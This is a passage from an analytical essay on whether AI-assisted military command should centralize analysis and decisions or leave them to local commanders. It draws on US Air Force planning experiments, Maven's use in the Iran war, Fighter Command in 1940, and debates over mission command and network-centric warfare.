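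Someone comparing all four numbers would send drone 1 south and drone 2 north, for a total of 6.4 + 8.0 = 14.4. That is nearly 50% more than in the first case, with the same two drones. Neither crew made a mistake in the first case. The better plan takes drone 1 away from the task it does best and gives the more valuable area to the weaker drone. Neither crew would have a reason to suggest this plan from its own row of the table.

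The crews could recover part of the loss by talking to each other. If drone 1's crew announces it is going north, drone 2 does better to go south, and the total rises to 9.0 + 2.4 = 11.4. Avoiding duplication therefore adds 1.6 points here, and comparing the drones with each other adds another 3.

The central plan depends on accurate numbers. If fog or a failing radar has cut drone 1's chance in the south from 0.8 to 0.4, sending it there yields only 3.2 + 8.0 = 11.2, slightly worse than the 11.4 from the opposite assignment. The plan remains better as long as that chance is above 0.425, so it can tolerate a large error, but drone 1's crew may be the only people who know about the radar. The arithmetic also does not determine who gives the order, since two crews with the same table and the same goal would arrive at the same assignment.

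There are about 3.6 million ways to pair ten drones with ten areas, and a computer can find the best one almost instantly. Real plans are more complicated. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the US Air Force's main planning experiments, gives the example of a bomber that could approach a target by several routes, each with different risks and different needs for refueling, reconnaissance, cyber support and attacks on air defenses. A tanker that supports one route can't support another at the same time.

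### The Air Force's planning experiments

Ohlund's experiments are called DASH, for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Each one isolates one step in the work of battle managers, who direct aircraft and match them to tasks. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* (2025), battle managers first work through a simulated scenario with their usual tools, which gives the Air Force a baseline. Software teams watch them, then have two weeks to write a program to help them.

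In the summer of 2025, six companies and one military team took part in DASH-2, an experiment in choosing a weapon for an already identified target. Major General Robert Claude said that staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. That is a 400-fold difference per plan, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Claude added that not all of the AI plans would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. In some early experiments, the Air Force had not given the software any weather data, which a human planner would have thought to ask about.

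The official account is more favorable. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software was about as accurate as people, and one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. Both accounts can be true, since people make planning errors too.

The same release reports that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 percent were valid, 90 of every 300 would be invalid, and a person would need some expertise to identify them. Staff would spend their time checking plans instead of writing them, and the 400-fold gain applies only to the writing.

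DASH-3 followed in September 2025 with a harder task. American, Canadian and British personnel had to produce whole plans, including routes, timing, fuel and supporting aircraft. Some problems were ordinary, such as planning an airstrike or moving aircraft from damaged bases to new ones. Others were well outside an air planner's routine, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. According to the Air Force's own account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), AI tools produced plans in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. It reports that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the plans people made.

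### What 97 percent against 48 percent compares

The 97 percent is the rate for the best tool, while the 48 percent is for the human participants as a group. The published results include neither the other tools' rates nor the best crew's. When several teams compete, the winner's score usually overstates its ability a little, because luck with the particular problems helps decide who wins. An air force would need to test the winning tool again on new problems to learn how good it is. The comparison still has some practical meaning, because an air force can buy the best tool and copy it everywhere but has to fill its headquarters with people of ordinary ability.

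The experiment's conditions also favored the software. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* reports that everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, with spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance, and that the humans forgot or misremembered much of it. They had an hour, were deliberately put under pressure, and worked with unclassified stand-ins for the networks and data they knew. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the winning tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use.

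No air operations center could function if half its plans were unworkable, so the 48 percent probably reflects the difficulty of the test more than the normal quality of staff work. Advocates can reasonably reply that people in wars also face unfamiliar problems in a hurry, and that this is when a commander would most want help. But there won't always be time in a war to clean the data first.

The Air Force both sponsored the experiment and evaluated the plans. It has published the two pass rates but not the detailed scoring criteria, and the public accounts do not indicate whether the evaluators knew which plans came from machines. A pass rate also can't show whether a plan was better than the alternatives. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, came to trust the tools but called some of their output "about 80% solutions", useful as a starting point.

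The experiments also left out parts of a real war. The simulation couldn't fully handle weather, so staff announced airfield closures and delays by hand. Producing plans is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how to reach an executable plan, and Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. The experiments didn't test contested communication links either. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the series did not focus on bandwidth or the number of communication pathways. The tools had their data from the start, and nobody tested how they would perform if half of it arrived late.

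The Air Force has since combined these steps in a larger experiment, called MASH, in May 2026. One program recommended what could be done about a target, a second ranked the weapons or other means of doing it, and a third built the supporting plan. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said the team could now finish five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken the week before. The team had also had a week's practice by then. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that the data were still being analyzed, and the service released no rate of viable plans to compare with DASH-3's. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes joint crews and data on their workload in the next experiment, which ended in September, but it also gives no accuracy figures.

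These experiments support the claim that software can search more options than a staff, but they provide much less evidence about how well it allocates scarce assets across the whole force. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, the official description of MASH, explains that the matching program took one desired effect, ranked the means of achieving it, and then repeated the process for the next. Followed literally, this procedure would put both drones in the north. A later step could catch the conflict, and a good developer would probably build one in, but the Air Force hasn't published a test in which the tools had to give one target a worse weapon so that the force as a whole did better.

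The wider search may also affect who decides. Ohlund pointed out that an Air Force battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber attack and can only prepare options for a general. The more often the best plan combines several services' weapons, the more often someone senior has to approve it.

### More than 13,000 targets in 38 days

Maven's largest test came in the war with Iran, where the United States began its air and missile campaign on February 28, 2026. The White House reported on April 8 that US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, including over 2,000 command and control targets, 1,500 air defense targets and 1,450 defense industry targets. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). IANS's *13,000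 strikes, 13 US troops killed in war with Iran* reports that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said more than 4,000 of the targets were "dynamic", meaning that they emerged during the fighting.

Those 4,000 are the best evidence for central analysis in the campaign. A mobile launcher may stay in place for less than an hour, and a force that must move detections by hand between separate systems will often be too late. The remaining 9,000 or so are weaker evidence about Maven, because a staff can prepare fixed targets long before a war. The government hasn't disclosed how many targets the software found first or how many of its suggestions officers rejected.

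CSIS credits Maven with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which it calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before. But the number of strikes also depends on factors other than analysis, such as how many aircraft and missiles are within range and how many of them the enemy can shoot down. The pace also slowed during the war. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) lists about 6,000 targets, or some 460 a day for that period. Over the next 25 days the average was nearer 280. This was probably because the force had already hit many of the obvious targets or was saving its munitions, rather than because the software got worse at finding targets.

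A count of targets is even less informative about the quality of the decisions. A strike on the wrong building, such as the school in Minab hit on the war's first day, adds as much to the total as a strike on a missile launcher. Judging the decisions would require knowing how often analysts identified the target correctly, how often destroying it served the purpose of the campaign, whom else the strike harmed, and what a staff without Maven would have chosen. In an interview with the journalist Katrina Manson, former Pentagon official Jon Bateman compares the fascination with such totals to the body counts of earlier wars (Bateman and Manson, 2026, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*). Manson distinguishes tactics from strategy, since software that speeds up strikes cannot establish whether the enemy will lose the will to fight.

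Some Pentagon figures come closer to measuring results. Caine said that US forces had destroyed about 80 percent of Iran's air defense systems, according to the U.S. Department of War. This is the attacker's own assessment, made within days of the last strikes it covers. Even if it is right, an air force so much stronger than its opponent might have destroyed as many with slower planning.

The campaign also exposed a gap in the analysis that a central system should do best. Croxton reports that Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September that the war had revealed the need for a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions stock. This is the problem of the two drones spread over time. The best missile for tonight's target may be one that the force will need more in two months, and the squadron that fires it cannot know this. Maven could rank the weapons for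 each target, but planners still could not see well enough how thousands of such choices would deplete the stock. Advocates can fairly reply that the remedy is more central analysis.

### How often the software recognizes what it sees

The accuracy of a shared picture depends on the detections that go into it. In figures published in 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. These figures are still quoted but describe an old system. Its developers have since had more than two years to collect data and improve the models, and computer vision has advanced a great deal. A single percentage is also not very informative, because it combines errors with very different consequences, such as missing a real tank and marking a school bus as a tank.

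The older results are more useful as evidence of how models perform when their surroundings change. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's 2026 book on Project Maven, cites models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan but only 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. According to Manson, the algorithms also performed poorly in the first weeks of the war in Ukraine because they had not been trained for snow or tanks. The Americans gathered more satellite imagery and had technology companies retrain the models overnight, and the software began to find Russian columns. A central system has an advantage here because an improvement made for one unit can reach all the others the next day.

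More recent official statements mostly cover speed and number of users rather than accuracy rates. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's image recognition in 2023, claims "high accuracy" in its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* but gives no rate. *The Maven Program*, by the contractor Everforth ECS, reproduces 2025 remarks in which the NGA's director said that the models' delay had improved by 80 percent in a year and that the number of users had more than doubled since January.

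Shelby Pierson, who used to direct analysis at the agency, considers the technology mature and blames slow adoption on institutions. *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026) also distinguishes two tasks that a single accuracy figure would combine. An analyst following troop movements often needs to know only that an object is a tank. Someone choosing targets may need to know whether it is a T-72 or a T-90, two Russian-designed tanks that look much alike, because the difference can matter legally and affect the risk of escalation. Telling them apart takes finely labeled images, which are hard to obtain and go out of date as the enemy modifies or disguises its equipment. Software could therefore be very good at mapping forces but still not good enough to nominate targets.

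### What China and Russia want from AI in command

Advocates also argue that if an opponent builds a working central system first, an army that has stayed with slower methods may not get the chance to catch up. Pierson imagines Chinese forces detecting movements across a whole theater in near-real time while American commanders wait for people to review the images. The scenario is meant to persuade American officials, and the works cited for it are American.

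China's stated ambitions point toward central AI analysis. Its 2019 defense white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe multi-domain precision warfare, a concept the People's Liberation Army began discussing in 2021. A network using big data and AI would find weak points in the American force, and units from several services would then strike them together. China's military press has also complained for years that some officers cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent or make decisions, which gives the army another reason to want advice from machines. None of this shows how well the Chinese systems work. Because American documents took up the subject before Chinese ones did, Manson suspects that American officials played up the fear of Chinese AI partly to win support for their own projects.

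The evidence on Russia is more detailed. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* draws on the General Staff's journals, official statements and more than 150 Telegram channels. Russian military writers want a single automated system linking sensors, commanders and weapons at every level. Its AI would forecast how a battle is likely to go, including how far and fast troops would advance and what losses they would take, and use the forecasts to develop courses of action for both sides. The commander would still make the decision. This use of AI is more ambitious and more centralized than ranking weapons for a target.

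Russia is a long way from building such a system. Its specialists say their image and signal recognition is in practical use or close to it, but their software for understanding text is barely out of the laboratory. The weakness in text software matters because commanders spend more than 55 percent of their planning time drafting and approving documents. An earlier attempt at a tactical network, which reached production in 2018, had unreliable links and was vulnerable to jamming.

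The war in Ukraine has pushed Russia to shift its effort toward smaller tools for particular jobs. The most successful is a set of programs called Glaz and Groza. A drone operator marks a target with one click on the controller. A teammate's tablet receives the coordinates, calculates the range and elevation for the guns, and corrects the aim based on where the first shell lands. The process now takes a few minutes instead of hours, and it needs no theater-wide picture.

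That is partly evidence against central analysis, because it shows that an army can greatly speed up its strikes without it. But CSIS attributes the failure of the larger system mainly to Soviet-era research institutes, paper questionnaires and scattered responsibility for data. Russia never had a working central system to compare with its tactical tools, and it hasn't given up on the idea. Since 2025 the defense ministry has been collecting drone footage and strike results from across the force in one database, which it uses to train its AI models. It is also developing a unified system to manage drone missions.

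## The case for central analysis with local decisions

The two drone crews could have found the better plan themselves if both had seen the whole table. A third group of officers and scholars prefers sharing information to issuing orders from headquarters wherever sharing is enough. They would pool information in a system that everyone can use and leave most decisions with the commanders who have to carry them out.

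### Sharing information tightly and authority loosely

Galey (2026) gives a recent version of this position in *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment*. Galey, a US Air Force major who specializes in directing aircraft in flight, builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents in complex technology. Perrow called a system tightly coupled if its steps depend on one another and follow quickly, with little slack, so a small failure can spread before anyone stops it. In a loosely coupled system, one part can wait or carry on by itself while people repair another.

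Galey applies the idea to military approvals. Suppose one headquarters must approve every strike in a theater, and it receives 20 requests an hour but can handle only 10. After three hours, 30 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait three hours. Since a mobile launcher may move within the hour, most of these approvals will come too late. If the enemy cuts the link to the headquarters, it can't approve any strikes.

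Galey's remedy is to give everyone the same understanding of the situation, the goals and the limits, and to give subordinates, before the fighting starts, the authority to act. Galey thinks the shared understanding makes delegation safer, because a general who knows that a captain sees the same situation and understands the same purpose has better grounds for expecting a sensible decision.

Headquarters would keep decisions that carry a high risk of escalation, commit extremely scarce assets, or have irreversible strategic consequences. Planners should list these exceptions in advance and keep the list short. For everything else, anyone who wants to keep a decision at headquarters should have to justify doing so. Galey also wants simpler plans, because a plan that depends on exact timing gives senior commanders a reason to step in whenever a unit departs from it.

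Two parts of this argument need more work. The exception for scarce assets could cover much of an air war, because tankers, jamming aircraft and long-range missiles are nearly always scarce. Perrow's warning also applies to information as well as authority. If every unit relies on one shared picture, an error in it will reach them all about as quickly as correct information.

### How Fighter Command met a raid in 1940

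Galey's main example is the air defense of Britain in the summer of 1940. Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding, who ran Fighter Command, described how the defense worked in an official despatch, *The Battle of Britain*, written in 1941 and published in 1946.

Radar stations along the south coast stood about 30 miles apart and detected aircraft at an average of about 80 miles, so German bombers flying at 200 miles an hour would cross the coast about 24 minutes after detection. Each station telephoned its plots to a filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters, where staff combined overlapping reports into a single track. They also had to work out whether the aircraft were German or British, with help from liaison officers who knew what the RAF's own bombers and coastal patrols were doing. Dowding called identifying aircraft the filter room's most difficult and most important task.

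The filter room then telephoned the track simultaneously to the operations rooms of Dowding, the group, which defended a large region, and the sectors within it. Every room had a map table with the same grid, though the group and sector tables covered smaller areas. Plotters marked the track with counters, switching colors every five minutes and removing each counter after fifteen, so nobody would mistake an old position for a current one.

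The group commander decided which sector should meet the raid and with how many fighters. The sector commander picked the squadrons and directed them to the enemy. To do this, the sector also had to know where its own fighters were, so selected aircraft automatically transmitted a radio signal for 15 seconds of every minute, and direction-finding stations on the ground took bearings on it. The controller could then radio an order such as "Vector 230", which meant "fly a course of 230 degrees". According to the Association of RAF Fighter Control Officers' *Understanding The Dowding System*, only the sectors spoke directly to the fighters at that stage.

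The radar faced out to sea, so once the bombers had crossed the coast, the volunteers of the Observer Corps followed them by sight and sound. Their reports went through local centers to the sectors and groups, and the groups then passed the tracks up to Dowding's headquarters. The people fighting the battle therefore had this information before the commander in chief did.

Galey writes that the sectors decided whether to launch fighters and engage, without waiting for London. Dowding's account gives them less authority, because the group had already chosen the sector and the size of the force. Headquarters identified incoming aircraft and, when it was unclear which group should handle a raid, assigned it to one. It also issued air raid warnings for about 130 districts. Dowding thought it "quite impossible to centralise Tactical control at Command Headquarters", and expected even the group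 commanders to be too busy during heavy fighting to handle the details of interception.

Fighter Command placed each decision roughly at the lowest level that could see everything the decision depended on, and for some decisions that level was quite high. The group chose among sectors because it could see all of them, and choosing among drones is the same kind of problem. Steering a squadron toward bombers a few miles away required only the sector's table, so the sector handled it.

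The system could not guide fighters accurately enough to intercept unlit bombers at night or single aircraft hiding in cloud, and radar estimates of a raid's size were sometimes wrong by three or four hundred percent. It also defended home territory and relied on a telephone network built in peacetime. Galey anticipates the objection that attacks are harder to coordinate, and responds with the Normandy campaign of 1944. Senior commanders set priorities for the whole air effort, and tactical air commands redirected their fighter-bombers as the ground battle changed. The campaign shows that delegation could work in a large offensive, but the Allies also had far more aircraft than the Germans, so it doesn't show how much delegation contributed to their success.

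Fighter Command also provides evidence against part of Galey's theory, his expectation that commanders who share a picture and a purpose will reach similar judgments. Headquarters normally laid down tactical methods, but Dowding writes in the despatch printed in The Gazette that intense fighting left no time for consultation, so Air Vice-Marshal Keith Park, whose group defended London and the southeast, acted on his own initiative from day to day. Trafford Leigh-Mallory, who commanded the neighboring group, drew on the same filter room and wanted just as much to defeat the Luftwaffe. Yet Park regarded Leigh-Mallory's squadrons as reinforcements to call on when he needed them, while Leigh-Mallory thought they should be free to fight over Park's area in their own right. Knowing where the Germans were did not resolve this disagreement over who controlled the battle. The prewar arrangements were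 vague on the point, and Dowding, the one commander with authority over both men, did not settle the quarrel.

### Why the US Air Force and Navy changed their doctrine

Unlike the Army, the US Air Force had long preferred central control before it came to this compromise. Kikuchi (2025), in *Mission Command in Networked Forces*, traces the preference partly to the American defeat at Kasserine Pass in Tunisia in 1943. Each air unit there answered to the ground commander it supported, and critics said this wasted airpower. The Air Force later adopted the rule of "centralized control and decentralized execution". One theater commander issues a detailed order through an air operations center, assigning aircraft to targets and missions, and pilots and controllers adapt on the spot.

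That arrangement depends on a large, fixed headquarters and its links to everyone else, both of which China or Russia could attack. General Hostage, then head of Air Combat Command, and Broadwell therefore proposed adding a middle layer in *Resilient Command and Control* (2014). Their formula, "centralized command, distributed control, and decentralized execution", entered the Air Force's basic doctrine in 2021.

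Under centralized command, one air commander remains responsible for the whole theater and sets its priorities. Distributed control lets a regional operations center, or a control aircraft such as an AWACS, plan and coordinate operations in its own area. Decentralized execution leaves decisions in the air to people such as the leader of a strike formation. For example, the theater commander might prioritize destroying the air defenses around a port. A control aircraft would assign available fighters and tankers to that job, and a flight leader who found the first target gone would switch to another.

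The commander can hand control to the middle layer, for instance to free the staff to concentrate on a region with heavier fighting. A subordinate center can also take control under rules agreed beforehand, after losing contact for a set time. Command itself does not transfer in either case. Hostage and Broadwell stress that units have to practice these handovers, since a center with no rules for taking control would wait.

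The Navy adopted mission command in 2020, a year before the Air Force. Kikuchi finds that both services adopted it for similar reasons. Each expected attacks on its communications and planned to scatter its forces. The Air Force wants to operate small groups of aircraft from many rough airfields, because long-range missiles threaten its big bases. The Navy wants to spread missile-armed ships over a wide area so they can attack from several directions. Ships also have a reason to keep silent even when their radios work, because transmissions can reveal their position.

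Scattered forces may still need more coordination. Suppose an enemy ship can shoot down eight missiles at a time, and three American ships carry six each. The enemy stops every missile if the ships fire separately, but ten get through if all 18 arrive together. The missiles can also fly farther than a ship's own sensors can see, so a distant headquarters may know more about the target than the captain who fires at it. Kikuchi cites the naval analyst Dmitry Filipoff, who for reasons like these would give the authority to fire anti-ship missiles to a more senior commander with a better view. Similarly, an Air Force wing commander at a dispersed base will probably not have enough supporting aircraft to put together a strong attack alone.

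Neighboring commanders might solve this among themselves. Kikuchi describes a scheme by Tom Clarity in which scattered ships receive a target's location when they briefly regain contact, or find the target with their own sensors. The ship closest to the target chooses the direction and timing of the attack, nearby ships follow its lead, and those farther off give cover. No headquarters has to approve the plan, but the captains must trust one another a great deal and understand what each other's ships can do, which can be hard, as the example of Park and Leigh-Mallory shows.

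### Two designs for the software

Advocates of the compromise disagree about what the shared software should show to a junior commander. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, propose deliberately giving senior and junior commanders different amounts of information. Matei is a communication scholar at Purdue University, and Reed is an Army intelligence warrant officer.

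The design has two stages. In "condensation", software turns video, reports and signals from the field into structured records that link places, units and events. In "distillation", it picks out what matters, guided by a few questions the commander has marked as critical, and sends it to whoever needs it. A battalion commander who would otherwise receive 40 reports of collapsed bridges gets one message instead: the main supply route is cut, and the software recommends another within four hours. The software may also rank several courses of action, which the commander can reject.

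Headquarters could look at all the data, while tactical teams would see only what helps them act quickly within their superior's intent. Matei and Reed defend this arrangement with research on information overload, which finds that more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse.

Galey, by contrast, wants commanders at every echelon to understand the wider context. Fighter Command's system was somewhere between Galey's design and Matei and Reed's. A sector's table covered a smaller area than Dowding's, but the controller knew its boundaries, and an empty table meant that nobody had reported a track in that area. Matei and Reed's software would leave out facts it classified as irrelevant, and an officer looking at a clean screen couldn't tell what had been removed.

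The evidence for the design is thin. The proposal opens with a fictional scene in which a Ukrainian captain calls in a strike after a single tailored alert. It cites one trial, an academic simulation run by systems-engineering students at West Point, in which AI aids cut the time from detecting a target to firing on it by 30 percent, from 11.0 minutes to 7.7. The trial does not show whether the decisions improved, or whether seeing less information helped anyone make them.

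In *DoD's JADC2 Strategy Should Empower Mission Command*, Clark and Patt criticize the Pentagon's effort to connect every sensor, commander and weapon, known as Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2). Writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, they doubt that such a network would survive a war with China. They would let the chain of command follow whatever communications are left, rather than build communications to fit a fixed chain of command. A field commander who can still reach two ships and a drone squadron would lead them, even if they normally answer to someone else.

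Such a commander would have unfamiliar forces and no large staff. An earlier Hudson Institute commentary likewise argues that dispersed commanders can't improvise plans without headquarters planners. Both works therefore propose giving them planning software. In Clark and Patt's version, the software starts from "playbooks", collections of plans from earlier operations and simulations, and adapts one to the forces at hand. When contact with headquarters returns, commanders share what they have learned and done, and headquarters concentrates on the longer term.

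The earlier commentary supports its case by comparing China's centralized response to COVID-19 with the more scattered American one. The military argument is better without this comparison, because the commentary dates from the first months of the pandemic, too soon to judge either response, and health officials don't have to work while an enemy jams their radios. Clark and Patt add that many commanders making their own choices would be harder for an enemy to predict, although this advantage would shrink if they all adapted the same playbooks.

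If the link to headquarters goes down, Matei and Reed's captain has only the last message and what the unit can see for itself. The Hudson captain still has a planner, but it may lack information about the other drone or the better crossing. A force could combine the two designs, but it would have to build and maintain both.

### When the ranking makes the choice

Defenders of mission command can object that this leaves the captain little to decide. In the earlier example, a company reaches a river and finds the bridge destroyed. Suppose the software finds three ways across, scores each from 0 to 10 for speed and for safety, and combines each route's two scores into one.

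| | Speed | Safety | Total if speed counts for 60% | Total if speed counts for 40% | Total if speed counts for 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use the ford | 9 | 4 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Share a neighboring unit's crossing | 6 | 7 | 6.4 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Repair the bridge | 3 | 8 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

Each option ranks first under one of the weightings, although the river is the same. A captain who accepts the top suggestion has formally made the decision, but whoever set the weights has picked the crossing. If the software doesn't include waiting for dark as an option, it gives that option no score.

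The choice of sources matters even earlier. Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical naval task group whose software maintains the shared picture and chooses which ships, aircraft and sensors to query based on its own estimate of where the picture has gaps. The same system therefore assembles the picture and assesses whether it is complete. When a new officer comes on watch, the software passes on its earlier inferences and the observations without marking which are which. If it inferred at two in the morning that a contact was a fishing boat, the officer who arrives at six may mistake that inference for something a person saw.

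In another of their scenarios, separate AI agents prepare the supply, strike and reconnaissance parts of one plan. Each part is sound, but they assume different positions for the same forces. Staff officers used to find such conflicts by talking to one another, and the commander who receives the merged plan may not know that no one has done so. Richard and colleagues constructed these scenarios by reasoning about how the systems work, so the scenarios show what could go wrong but not how often.

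People have held this kind of power too. According to the Association of RAF Fighter Control Officers, the Observer Corps could not start a new track over land and could only follow one that the filter room had already recognized. An observer who saw an aircraft that radar had missed could not add it to the map as a new track. Algorithms would do similar filtering in Hostage and Broadwell's proposed "combat cloud", a network in which aircraft and ground stations pool their data. They would discard outlying reports to protect the picture from honest mistakes and from false data planted by the enemy, but they could also discard an accurate report from the first scout to see something unexpected.

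Advocates can fairly answer that commanders have never worked from raw facts, because a staff always summarizes for them. A brigade commander approves a ranked target list before a drone takes off, and that list settles much of the later decision, but the commander can question the officer who drafted it. The weights in the river example could be handled the same way. If the brigade commander decides that speed counts for 60 percent, the number is a crude statement of intent, and a captain who can see it knows what to challenge. But if a contractor set the number months earlier and nobody in the brigade knows it exists, someone outside the chain of command has made part of the decision.

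### Which remedies anyone has tested

Advocates propose several ways to keep the decision with the local commander. The simplest is for the software to offer more than one course of action. This helps only if the options really differ, since a list of ten routes to the same target omits the option of not striking it. The published results of the Air Force's planning experiments cover the speed and validity of the plans, but not whether crews chose better from ten options than from three, or whether drafting their own plan first would have improved their choice.

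Another remedy is to display how uncertain the software's output is. Researchers have tested this, mostly outside military command, and Richard and colleagues find the results mixed. Showing operators more about what a system is doing tends to improve their awareness and performance, but some displays add mental work or help with one task and not another. In some tasks, displays of uncertainty help people judge when to rely on a system. Explanations can make a wrong answer sound more plausible. A confidence figure also applies only to the question the software was answering. The software might give a 90 percent probability that an object is a launcher but no estimate of whether destroying it would help the company cross the river.

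The most demanding remedy would let the captain open the underlying reports, add new ones, change the weights and refuse the advice. It comes closest to meeting the objection, because it gives the captain some control over the analysis as well as the final choice. Research on other kinds of automation suggests that the captain would need time to use these powers well. In the studies Richard and colleagues review, more automation usually improved routine performance and often reduced workload, but people noticed less of what was going on and recovered worse when the automation failed. For people supervising remote or multiple machines, the time available to intervene was one of the best predictors of how well they took over. A captain with 30 seconds to examine a recommendation has little chance of finding a reason to overrule it.

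Armies also need to choose carefully how they measure success. Matei and Reed suggest tracking how often commanders adopt the software's recommendations, as a sign of trust. Richard and colleagues point out that approvals rise both when a system improves and when approving becomes a habit, so they would record refusals and the reasons for them.

A field exercise could distinguish between these two explanations. Half the companies would receive a ranked list, and the other half would receive the same options in random order, along with the underlying reports and the ability to change the weights. In some problems, the best answer would depend on a fact that only the company could discover, such as an unguarded ford. Counting how many captains in each group found the best answer to those problems would measure how much local judgment the software had left them.

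## Does a better central picture lead commanders to delegate or to intervene?

Even when the software leaves the choice of a river crossing to the captain, a general watching on video can call and make the choice instead. The compromise between central analysis and local decisions works only if senior commanders mostly don't intervene in operations they can watch. In the 1990s, when computer networks were the new technology, American officers began arguing about whether commanders would hold back.

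### What network-centric warfare promised

Network-centric warfare is the theory that linking sensors, commanders and weapons multiplies a force's power. In *Network Centric Warfare*, Cebrowski and Garstka (1998) expected networked units to coordinate with one another without waiting for detailed orders, which they called self-synchronization. The two drone crews would be self-synchronizing if they used a shared table to choose their search areas.

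The Pentagon adopted network-centric warfare as the basis for reorganizing its forces. In 2001 it told Congress that a well-networked force shares more information, according to *Network Centric Warfare Case Study* by Cammons, Tisserand and colleagues. It argued that sharing improves the information and gives units a common awareness of the situation, which lets them coordinate themselves and act faster, so the force fights better. An official guide, *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare*, presented the approach as a way to make full use of the trust the military places in its junior leaders.

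David Alberts and Richard Hayes went furthest toward delegation in their 2003 book *Power to the Edge*. They wanted people in contact with the enemy to have both the information and the authority to act on it. Senior commanders would set conditions such as intent, resources and rules of engagement, and units would coordinate among themselves.

This reasoning accounts for what subordinates will do once they see more, but not for what their superiors will do. The same network lets a general watch a platoon, and the theory gives no reason why the general would refrain from directing it. Cammons and colleagues largely supported the theory, but they warned senior commanders not to "yield to the temptation to direct minor actions", because doing so could cancel the benefits of the network. They recommended strong leaders, trust and realistic training, much as defenders of mission command always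 had.

### The critics and their generals

Colonel T. X. Hammes of the Marine Corps replied to the 1998 article in the same naval journal with *War Isn't A Rational Business*. He objected that the article's evidence for what networks would do in war came from studies of companies.

In a 2003 study, *Crack in the Foundation*, H. R. McMaster, then an Army officer, disputed the planners' assumption behind the concept that American forces would know the battlefield with near certainty. He argued that much of the uncertainty in war comes from an enemy who hides, adapts and has political aims, and that better sensors can't remove it. This matters for delegation because a general who wrongly believes the picture is complete has less reason to ask what a captain knows.

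Milan Vego, a professor at the US Naval War College, expected networks to draw senior commanders into tactical decisions and subordinates to lose the habit of initiative as a result. If he is right, networks tend to centralize command whatever their designers intend.

The best-known stories come from Peter Singer's 2009 article *Tactical Generals*. A four-star general told Singer about watching Predator drone video for two hours as insurgents came and went at a compound. The general then personally ordered the strike and chose the size of the bomb. In another case, a special operations captain was hunting an escaped insurgent in Iraq when a general, watching from Baghdad, radioed instructions on where to place individual soldiers.

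Reserving the decision to strike a compound is much easier to defend than positioning another officer's soldiers from a distant headquarters. A strike may kill civilians, the general will answer for it, and the target stayed in place long enough for a careful look. Under Army doctrine, a senior commander could reasonably have reserved that decision. When it came to positioning the soldiers, the captain could see the ground, while the general could see only what the camera was pointing at.

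Colonel Mark Boone argued in the Marine Corps Gazette (2021) that, over two decades of such wars, constant drone video and uninterrupted communications had moved decisions that belonged to captains up to colonels. His article is an experienced officer's opinion and contains no count of decisions. He also cited the strict avoidance of civilian casualties in counterinsurgency, which led commanders to restrict who could approve a strike. If that was the main reason, video only made it easier to carry out a policy commanders would have wanted anyway, and authority should move back down in a larger war.

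Some officers came to favor close contact with their superiors. According to a short MIT Technology Review piece on lessons from Iraq, many military leaders had opposed teleconferencing in wartime because they feared premature decisions, but most changed their minds. Teleconferencing gave remote commanders a better sense of the battlefield and helped troops understand what their superiors wanted, and decisions were reportedly quicker and better. This evidence is also anecdotal, but it suggests that a conversation with a superior isn't always interference.

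### When it is worth asking the boss

Economists have studied a similar problem in companies. In a model published in 2000, Luis Garicano treats an organization as a way of solving problems that vary in difficulty. Workers learn to solve the common ones and refer the rest to a specialist above them. Referring a problem takes the specialist's time, but learning to solve it also takes time and effort. Workers should therefore refer a problem when the specialist's greater expertise justifies the time spent on the referral.

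Suppose that, for the company looking for a way across the river, the right choice is worth 100 points to the brigade and the wrong one nothing. If the captain chooses correctly 70 percent of the time and the brigade commander 90 percent, asking the commander gains 20 points on average. But asking takes time, during which an enemy patrol may reach the ford, and it takes the commander's attention away from other work.

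| | Captain alone | Brigade commander | Gain from asking | Cost of asking | Who should decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old radios and paper maps | 70 | 90 | 20 | 30 | Captain |
| Faster communication | 70 | 90 | 20 | 10 | Brigade commander |
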